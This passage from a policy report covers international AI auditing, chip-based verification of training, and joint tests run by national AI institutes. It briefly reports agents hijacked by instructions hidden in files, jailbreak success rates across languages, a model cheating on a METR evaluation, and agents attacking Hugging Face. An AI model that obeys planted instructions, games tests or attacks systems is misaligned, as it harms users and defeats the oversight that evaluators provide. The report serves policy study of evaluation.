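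Import bans are also harder to enforce on software than on aircraft, since people can download a model from abroad. The proposal leaves out military AI, which could be among the most dangerous. And countries whose regulators can't afford AI experts might lose access to chips even if nobody there was building anything risky. Still, the design gives governments a reason to supervise developers properly, which technical recognition alone doesn't do.

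### A shared overseer for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also propose several tiers of accreditation, with endorsements for specialities. They don't describe a specific international version, but several governments could endorse the same body and write its register of approved auditors into their laws, much as Global ACI's model clause does for accreditation.

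In the Singaporean case, a biology endorsement would show the AI Office that someone had checked the auditor's ability to run the biological test. The developer would need only one audit for all the participating countries, and a dishonest auditor would lose its approval in all of them at once. Governments that already share classified information might also accept one another's security clearances.

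The main objection is that governments would have to give up some control. If the body struck off an American auditor for approving an American model, the US government might ignore the decision. A body that needed every government's consent might also revise its standards too slowly. The members of ILAC and IAF already worked together and had established standards, but they still took more than six years to replace the two organisations with one after agreeing to do so, and the new rules nearly split the Europeans from the rest. AI auditors don't have such standards yet, so a few willing governments would do better to agree on rules for auditors' conduct first.

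### Verification between rivals

A shared overseer depends on some trust between governments. A treaty between rivals, such as one limiting the training of very large models, would have to work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues intend their highest assurance level, AAL-4, for this situation.

Arms control deals with distrust by letting each side inspect the other. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Because each country relied on its own inspectors, neither had to recognise the other's as impartial. The Americans could X-ray canisters leaving Votkinsk to check that a permitted missile wasn't hiding a banned one, without taking the missile apart.

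Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests an equivalent for AI training. Specialised chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and check whether the snapshots matched the declared training. They would also track where chips went after leaving the factory, so that a country couldn't evade inspection by building an undeclared data centre. Much of the checking could happen in a facility that both sides trusted, which would limit how much the inspectors learned about the model.

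This would require secure hardware, reliable chip records and a way to test for tampering. A government would have to accept all of them in some of its most valuable laboratories. Countries may already own chips that nobody tracked when they were sold. A training limit is harder to define than a missile ban. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, a limit that inspectors can verify today may soon be too high to catch the models it was meant for, so the parties would have to keep renegotiating it.

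## International evaluation bodies and the uneven spread of capacity

AI has no international inspectors like those who lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk. Six international arrangements deal with AI evaluation or the evidence behind it, but none can inspect a developer, accredit an auditor or require a company to run a test.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Resources | What it produces |
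|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Members' own staff | Joint tests and guidance for evaluators |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, advised by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | A secretariat provided by the UK | A review of existing research |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations | A yearly report and shorter briefs |
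| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, companies and researchers | The same | A yearly meeting of up to two days, with a summary |
| OECD reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | OECD staff | Companies' answers to a standard set of questions |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Not announced | Talks and a channel for AI incidents |

### The network and the safety report

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement described them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). A year later, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven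 forward*).

The members don't all want the same things from the network. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI, the American institute, would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as to promote good measurement. That is normal for a government agency, but it gives other countries a reason to want their own evidence about American models.

One member, the EU's AI Office, has legal powers over developers under the AI Act, but the other nine members don't share them.

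The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK government has promised to provide the secretariat, which UK AISI hosts, until the report has a long-term international host. Britain therefore supports both the report and the network, so a British budget cut could weaken both.

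A government with no AI experts can use the report to find out what researchers know and where they disagree. But the report summarises published work, so the government can't use it to judge whether a model released last week is safe.

### The United Nations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar limit. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lets it assess existing research and requires its yearly report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution excludes military AI, gives the panel no right to demand evidence from companies, and doesn't guarantee it its own budget.

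The Assembly chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates and approved them by 117 votes to two, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Four work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

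The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report in three months, while the UN climate panel's assessments take six to seven years. This speed leaves less time for outside review. In September 2026, the panel warned in its brief on the Hugging Face attack, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that stopping the attack didn't show that people can reliably control AI agents. Unlike the METR and Redwood researchers, to whom OpenAI gave access, the panel depends on what companies and other investigators release.

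The panel presents its yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of the New York meeting must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the dialogue should continue, in the session that starts in September 2027.

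### Self-reporting and a channel for incidents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, a set of voluntary commitments for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer standard questions about how they identify risks, test models and protect them from theft, and the OECD publishes the answers. These are first-party statements, but because every company answers the same questions, readers can compare the answers and auditors can check them.

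In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, because a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But each side would learn only what the other chose to tell it.

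### Three joint tests

The network's joint tests are the best evidence on whether institutes in different countries can get the same result. In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. Their scores differed even though their technical staff met every week.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that on school maths problems the model scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. The three teams compared their code and records and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

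A reading test produced a larger gap that nobody could attribute to a bug. Some of its questions had no answer in the text, to check whether the model would make one up. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The American team had spent more time improving its instructions and had told the model to reason step by step. All three scores could be correct, because they measured the model's performance with different amounts of help. If three friendly governments' scores can differ by nearly ten points on a public test, a regulator should ask how a foreign institute ran its test before accepting the score.

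The second exercise tested safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Another AI model and native speakers at the other institutes then judged the answers.

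Human judges found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in other languages were usually slightly worse than those in English, but there were exceptions. On privacy, for example, answers in English did worse than those in the best other language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents that could use simulated tools such as email and banking. Each agent attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data.

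The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent failed a task if it did something harmful, but also if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete one. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. A more capable agent might therefore score better without being any less willing to commit fraud.

In a separate part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office examined how test settings affect hacking scores. They ran two models on two sets of hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each challenge. The choice of challenge set had the largest effect. Changing the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, lowered one model's scores but not the other's.

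On the harder set, doubling one model's text allowance hardly improved its results, even though it had used up the original allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts. On the easier set, the two models had mixed results on 49% and 57% of the challenges, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. An institute that could afford only one attempt per challenge could therefore easily misjudge what a model can do. The uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts, so an institute may not need to pay for ten.

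Anyone can download nearly all the models tested in these exercises, so the institutes learned a lot about working together but little about testing a developer's secret models. The United States helped lead the first exercise but doesn't appear among the participants in the other two, although the hacking tests used software its institute had written.

### Who has evaluators

The network's ten members have very unequal resources, and China and India don't belong to it. The published figures below come from different years and measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

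| Body | Published staff or money |
|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff (2025) |
| US institute, now CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, many of whom work on policy or enforcement (2025) |
| Japan's institute | About 30 staff, with a government aim of about 200 (late 2025) |
| South Korea's institute | About 30 staff planned (2024) |
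| Singapore's institute | S$50 million for the university centre that hosts it (2022) |
| India's institute | About $2.5 million for the safety part of the national AI programme (2024) |
| China's AI Safety and Development Association | Links existing research institutions, which have their own staff (2025) |

The British institute's yearly budget was more than eight times what Congress allowed the American institute, even though most of the leading developers are American. In six months of 2026, METR alone raised commitments worth about seven times the amount Congress allowed. But the American institute can call on other government laboratories, so it can do more than its own budget would pay for.

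Smaller institutes also use outside experts. Australia used researchers from CSIRO, its national science agency, for its part of the language tests, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

Kenya is the network's only African member, and no Latin American country belongs to it. Brazil and Chile have advisers on the International AI Safety Report, but commenting on a research review doesn't give a country staff who can test models.

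*国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports that Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel, said at the first Global Dialogue that countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity to do technical assessments and safety audits and to write standards. Song heads an AI institute in Shanghai and also praised China's help for developing countries, so the speech was partly promotion. The network's membership still supports the point about capacity.

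### How Singapore built its capacity

Singapore has about six million people and no frontier developer, but it led or helped lead all three joint exercises. It started building testing tools early. The government released the first version of AI Verify, its testing framework, in 2022 and made the software free for anyone to use and change in 2023. In 2024 it released Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models. The network used Moonshot for its language tests, so other countries' institutes have worked with Singapore's software and instructions for judging answers.

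Singapore's government also helped to create customers for testers. From February to May 2025, its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested finished applications in fields such as health care and finance, where testers have to consider what could go wrong for a particular hospital or bank. Standard test questions often did not suit these applications, and testers sometimes had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. Later in 2025 the government turned the pilot into a permanent programme.

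These weren't independent audits, because the organisations volunteered and decided with the testers what to test. But the testers got practice on real products, and their customers learned what testing involves before any law required it. The Singaporean institute has since written advice on testing whole AI systems, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises.

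Singapore would struggle to match Britain's work on whether AI could help people make biological weapons. It chose work that needs less money and no access to secret models, and its four official languages make it well suited to that work. Other small countries could copy Singapore more easily than UK AISI, though few have Singapore's wealth or its concentration of technology companies.

### What someone else's test leaves out

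A British test of whether a model can find software flaws is useful in any country that uses the same software, but a test of whether the model refuses to help with a crime is less useful where people will ask for that help in another language.

The average results in the second joint exercise hide worrying differences between tests and between models. On average, the models generally stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English scores. But Japan's institute found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese. In French, the average gap was only about one point because better results than in English on some privacy questions offset results 8 to 10 points worse on attempts to override the models' instructions. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points, so a country that relied on a general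 finding about "AI models" could easily pick the worse one.

Translating an English test doesn't solve the problem. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which made the request sound innocent. The model's answer to the Malay prompt therefore showed little about how it would respond to a Malay speaker asking for help with forgery.

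Even a safe score can mislead. Canada's institute found that some answers in Telugu, a language of southern India, were so garbled that a judge could mark them as safe. If a model's answers are harmless only because they are garbled, an update that improves its Telugu could make it more dangerous.

AI judges can miss many of the unacceptable answers that human evaluators catch, so they are an unreliable substitute in countries that lack evaluators. In one set of Japanese tests, human judges marked 111 of 800 answers as unacceptable. The AI judge accepted 59 of those, so an institute that relied on it would have missed more than half of them. Many of the answers that AI judges wrongly accepted across the exercise began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In the third exercise, AI judges disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, languages in which human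 evaluators are also hard to find.

Evaluators who speak a language may live under different laws from many of the people who use a model in that language. Canada's institute also tested Cantonese. It used the Hong Kong dialect but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts meant to request something illegal no longer did. Australia's institute judged the Mandarin answers. Both institutes worked carefully, but neither could establish whether a model is safe to use in Hyderabad or Beijing.

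The models in the second exercise are now old, and newer ones may handle these languages better. Each result also came from a single run with few human judges. But nobody can assume that the gaps have closed, because tests still concentrate on languages with plenty of digital text, according to *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), a review of 2,024 studies.

### Should a few institutes test for everyone?

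Few people can test frontier AI, so it may seem wasteful for every country to build its own institute. One excellent test of biological risks is more useful than 20 poor ones, and a developer is more likely to share an unreleased model with two or three governments than with 50. One country's findings are also relevant to the others, because a model that can help someone make a nerve agent can do so anywhere.

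Pooling can work for languages too. Singapore ran the second exercise for all the institutes, which left the others free to judge the answers. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a single benchmark covering up to 200 languages, far more than any national institute could manage alone.

But that benchmark measures skills such as translation and mathematics, and a model can be fluent in a language yet have weak safeguards in it. Countries that rely on another government's institute also get only what that institute publishes, which is usually little about unreleased models. And if the institute has promised to advocate for its own country's interests, foreign readers will wonder what it left out.

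A sensible division would leave the expensive tests for universal dangers to a few strong institutes and have each country, or a group of countries with a common language, test how models behave in local use. Every government would still need a few people who can read a foreign test report and ask the right questions about it. The UK AI Security Institute passes on the French institute's advice that evaluators with little money should first identify the decision the test should inform, then start with a quick, cheap test and go deeper only if it finds something.

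Kenya's part in the third exercise shows that even a small contribution can be useful. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. Other institutes then translated the tasks and judged how the agents handled them in other languages.

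## Why evaluation has lagged behind deployment

People who say that AI evaluation has fallen behind rarely specify what it has fallen behind. One testable version of the claim is that people start relying on new AI systems well before an independent assessor with adequate access has reported on them, and that this delay isn't getting shorter.

### How large is the lag?

AI systems and their use change much faster than the institutions that are supposed to check them.

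| Event | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| The length of software task that models can complete doubles | About three months |
| Anthropic releases a new version of Claude Opus | About three months, from May 2025 to February 2026 |
| ChatGPT's weekly users double | About eight months, from November 2023 to October 2025 |
| An American firm gets accredited to certify AI management | Often up to a year |
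| Standards bodies publish rules for AI management certifiers | 19 months after the standard that those certifiers apply |
| European bodies finish the main standards for the AI Act | About 20 months past the first deadline, if they finish this year |
| A frontier auditor finishes training | Unknown, because there is no agreed qualification |

The first row comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, task length grows about 17-fold in the year that a certifier may need to get accredited. The ChatGPT row uses OpenAI's own figures of 100 million and 800 million weekly users.

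Rules can change more slowly than products without lagging behind them. Brake rules, for example, don't need rewriting whenever a carmaker launches a new model. Lag in AI evaluation is better measured by the delay between a release and its first independent assessment, and by the share of releases that are ever assessed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some direct evidence on both. It states that METR's limited capacity may delay its measurements for some time after a release, and that METR may skip some releases entirely.

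No industry-wide record shows how much audit capacity exists or how fast it is growing. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for public reports on both, at least quarterly. There is strong evidence that evaluation lags behind deployment but, until those reports exist, only weak evidence that the lag is widening. METR did assess GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, and outsiders examined more of the companies' internal controls in 2026 than in 2025.

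Incident counts are a poor substitute for evaluation. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55% rise, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). But use of AI grew faster, and people may have become better at reporting problems.

Counting AI provisions also makes oversight look more advanced than it is. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined, which ranged from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law.

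### Immature tests and slow standards

One explanation for the lag is that nobody knows how to do the tests. If this were the main cause, auditors would do well wherever an accepted test exists, and extra money would achieve little until researchers had better methods. Europe's platform audits fit this pattern. Auditors readily failed platforms for sending messages late but had no accepted test for harm to elections.

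Frontier models are also becoming harder to test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original time horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR has to keep building longer ones. Nine months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

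AI hasn't yet relieved the shortage of good tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

But much of an audit needs no new science. An auditor can use methods that accountants have used for generations to find out whether a company ran a test before launch and who approved the result. Outsiders rarely make these checks at frontier developers either. Auditors struggle to judge whether a model is dangerous because the tests are immature, but that does not explain why so few of them check whether companies keep their promises.

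A related explanation is that models change faster than standards. Brundage and colleagues note that standards bodies take years to update traditional standards, while AI capabilities can change completely within months. This is a good reason to expect any detailed test to go out of date, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of general rules. Computer networks also change quickly, and the testers companies hire to break into them keep up by looking for new weaknesses instead of following a fixed list.

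### Closed doors and missing customers

Evaluators need access to models and records, and developers still largely decide who gets it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report using only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic didn't redact anything, and METR expected better terms in future, but a company that can veto a review can also prevent the public from learning that it took place.

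Limited access to models has held back auditing, but it isn't the only obstacle. Outsiders test downloadable models more freely than others, and national institutes used them for nearly all of their joint exercises. Yet even these models haven't had thorough audits, because a model's weights contain no record of how its developer decided to release it, and nobody has had much reason to pay for a fuller investigation.

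An audit costs money and may embarrass the company, so a developer needs some reward for buying one. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories for voluntary testing when customers avoid products without a trusted mark. Most AI customers haven't insisted on anything similar, and some developers hardly need customers for now. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that isn't prioritizing product releases.

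Insurers could charge audited companies lower premiums, but they need audit data to set those premiums, and developers have little reason to buy audits until the discount exists. Some insurers have instead begun excluding harm caused by AI from their policies. Courts have yet to settle what counts as reasonable care in releasing a frontier model, so developers also can't be sure that an audit would help them in a lawsuit.

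Until 2026, weak demand was probably the best explanation for the lack of company-wide audits. Then Illinois passed its law, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. More than 200 researchers and evaluators also signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Demand is now rising so fast that the supply of auditors has become the more urgent problem.

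### Too few people

If Maurice Chiodo is right that an audit team must match the development team role for role, the audits required by a strict law would take many people.

According to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), a Massachusetts bill would require a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. If the same requirements applied to the six companies in the White House accord, they would need 18 risk evaluations a year. If each evaluation took a team of 12 specialists ten weeks, about as long as METR spent on Anthropic's sabotage report, the total would be 2,160 person-weeks, or 48 people working 45 weeks each. The six compliance audits would add to that total.

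METR had 35 staff in August 2026, and not all of them are evaluators. Forty-eight people is a small number for such a rich industry, but they would have to include some who have trained very large models, some who understand viruses and some who can break into data centres. "The AI universe is a very small one," Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin.

METR can raise the money it needs but is limited by talent, according to its founder, Beth Barnes. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview, reports her view and puts METR's highest advertised salary at about $503,000. The usual explanation for the lag is that developers pay better. The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* reports that Meta was offering an engineer's peers between $1 million and $1.4 million a year in total. METR, however,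 describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI companies. Higher pay might attract a few more people from developers, but it wouldn't quickly create more people with the necessary experience.

Universities are the most obvious place to find auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving graduate students and academics extra training and letting them work on audits part-time. This would enlarge the pool, though few academics have seen how a frontier developer trains its models, and many may hope to work for one.

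### Free riders and rivals

A good test for biological risks can help every country, whoever paid for it. Economists call this a public good, and expect governments to spend too little on it because each would rather use what another has paid for. This would explain why most national institutes are small, but not why Britain spends so much on its institute or why Singapore gives its testing software away.

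Tests are also an unusual kind of public good, because a published test may end up in a model's training data and stop working. A government therefore has a good reason to keep its best tests secret, and other countries can't free-ride on a test they can't see. Governments that wanted to split the cost of a test would have to share its contents. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would fund and accredit American assessors. An international version would also have to decide which governments could see the test questions.

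The last explanation is that governments treat AI as a matter of security and rivalry. If so, they would cooperate on harmless tests but keep foreigners away from their companies' most advanced models, which is roughly what has happened. According to Schwab and colleagues, the British think tank Chatham House goes further, arguing that real coordination is impossible while private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry prevents binding commitments, and international institutions can't enforce anything. The think tank expects this to change only after a cross-border AI crisis.

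Rivalry can also make a government test more. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and kept funding it generously. Rivalry can't explain why friendly countries play such unequal roles in joint work.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the ten member institutes did in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. The paper also studied 12 evaluation projects in Africa. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", because a country can contribute good work and still be unable to repeat the test the next year if its partners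 lose interest.

### What is specifically international

The United States has most of the leading developers and many of the best evaluators, but in January 2026 it had no frontier audits that fully met Brundage and colleagues' definition. Foreign rivalry and a shortage of local companies can't explain the lack of audits there. Immature tests, slow standards, weak demand and developers' control over access affect every country.

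Britain and Kenya face the same models and the same immature science. They differ in evaluation capacity because money, computing power, experienced staff and access are concentrated near the developers. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power for their work.

Countries without a frontier developer also have little legal power over one. In the jurisdictions they sampled outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding evaluation duty on a model's developer, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. These countries can't rely on Europe's rules alone, because a developer can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum while selling the same model to both. But where Europe requires a change to the model itself, other countries may benefit, because making a separate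 model for each market is expensive.

### Medicines, aircraft and disaster

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The mixture killed more than 100 people. The company hadn't tested it for safety, and no law required the company to. A year later, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. From 1957 to 1961, thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around the world. In 1962 Congress also required evidence that a drug works.

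These disasters gave legislators a reason to act on ideas they already had. A bill to tighten the drug laws had been before Congress since 1933, and senators were investigating the drug industry before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. The United States escaped the worst of thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, refused to approve it without better evidence. Her caution didn't protect people in the dozens of countries that allowed the drug, much as a good American AI evaluation may not help a country that never sees the result.

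In aviation, by contrast, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 made some certification compulsory with the support of industry leaders, who believed that the aeroplane "could not reach its full commercial potential" without federal safety rules. Crashes were common by then, but no single disaster forced the change. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created a new agency with much stronger control of the airspace.

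So disaster wasn't necessary for oversight to begin, although it usually preceded the strictest rules. AI has followed a similar pattern so far. Illinois required audits even though no mass-casualty accident had occurred. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", where Chris Painter testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The attack was a break-in that killed no one, which suggests a serious warning can be enough to get legislators' attention.

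AI companies have less commercial reason to want strict rules than early airlines did. An airline needed to persuade nervous passengers to board, whereas ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users without an independent audit. The worst AI accidents might also harm people who never bought the product. Still, a developer has some reason to worry about a careless rival. Brundage and colleagues point out that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident set back the whole industry, including companies with safer plants.

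AI regulators have had much less time than aviation regulators had to learn from small accidents before the technology became part of ordinary life. This is true even though AI oversight isn't especially late in years. Illinois will require auditors just over five years after ChatGPT's release, while the 1926 Act came 23 years after the first powered flight, when few people had flown.

### The case for waiting

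Some people think governments should wait until auditors have better methods, because a weak audit can give false reassurance and early accreditation can entrench a bad test.

The history of medicines partly supports this view. Suitable safety tests already existed in 1937, and a simple animal experiment could have revealed the poison, but no law required one. Reliable ways of showing that a drug works were less developed, and the best-known early randomised trial, of a tuberculosis drug, wasn't published until 1948. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938 and of effectiveness in 1962, so it ended up asking for each kind of evidence when scientists could reasonably provide it.

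AI legislators could deliberately start with audits of records and procedures, then add judgements about dangerous abilities as the tests improve. Waiting until everything is ready would leave developers' own tests as the main evidence in the meantime. It would also slow progress on the tests, because evaluators often find a test's faults only when they use it on a new model, as METR did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

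### Liability or government testing instead

Another objection is that society wouldn't need an audit profession if developers had to pay for all the harm they caused. They would have a reason to find the best safety measures themselves, and nobody would have to worry about auditors being too friendly with them. This approach is attractive for ordinary harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, but it works badly for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and money can't undo deaths. Victims would also have to prove that a particular model caused the harm, which may be impossible without the kind of records an auditor would have asked for.

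Direct government testing is the stronger alternative. A public institute doesn't need a developer's fees, can use classified information about weapons, and can answer to voters. Brundage and colleagues reply that governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with new models, and that giving them the main auditing role would concentrate too much power. Irwin reports that most Americans working on the subject assume government would be too slow and too political, and that critics say the same of the Food and Drug Administration.

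Hiring technical staff is less of an obstacle to government evaluation than it seems. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, about three times METR's entire staff a year later. The political objection is serious, because governments also want their own AI companies to succeed.

Governments seem best placed to test for weapons and other dangers that involve secrets, especially while there are few developers to examine. Private auditors are better suited to the larger and more routine job of checking companies' records and controls. But the government still needs enough experts of its own to notice bad audits, as the Boeing case showed.

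### Matching remedies to causes

| Cause | Where it matters | Remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature tests | Everywhere | Public money for research on tests | Good tests may take years |
| Slow standards | Everywhere | Fixed goals in law, with methods that experts can update | Companies may look for auditors who choose easy methods |
| Developers control access | Everywhere, but worse in countries without a developer | A legal right of access | Companies and governments still have secrets to protect |
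| Weak demand | Everywhere | Procurement rules, clearer insurance and mandatory audits | Demand may grow faster than the supply of good auditors |
| Few experts | Everywhere, but worse far from the developers | Training for academics and legal protection for auditors | New auditors still need experience with frontier models |
| Countries rely on others to pay for tests | Mainly between countries | Joint funding, with shared control of computing and results | Tests may leak |
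| Security and rivalry | Mainly between countries | Joint testing by allies, and inspection methods that protect secrets | Rivals may still hide their best models |

Procurement is the easiest way to create demand for audits, because a government can refuse to buy an unaudited model without regulating the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest starting with health and defence, and specifying the assurance level and the auditor's qualifications. Several small countries could adopt the same requirement and give a developer one large customer to satisfy instead of many small ones. A company that doesn't sell to governments could ignore the requirement.

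One proposal is for governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from general policies. Either decision would help, because insurers that have to cover AI will want evidence about its risks, and if they may exclude it, businesses will look for specialist policies. American officials helped to settle a similar uncertainty over cyberattacks. But insurance suits harms that occur often enough to price, and it can't do much about a disaster with no precedent.

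Legal protection for auditors and researchers would help increase the supply of audits. A developer whose share price falls could sue an auditor who publishes an honest but damaging report, and most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. Auditors therefore have good reason to refuse the riskiest clients, who need them most. Researchers who test models without a contract can also lose their accounts for breaking the terms of use.

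A "safe harbour" would protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules on handling secrets and disclosing problems. Developers could already promise much of this protection in their contracts. Lawmakers would have to write the exemption narrowly, because if the law protected both an auditor who missed a danger and the developer who passed the audit, victims would have nobody to sue.

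If a law requires audits before there are enough competent auditors to do them, companies will hire incompetent ones. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, two members of Congress, told Irwin they were drafting a bill to have the government do some of the testing until enough private auditors were ready.
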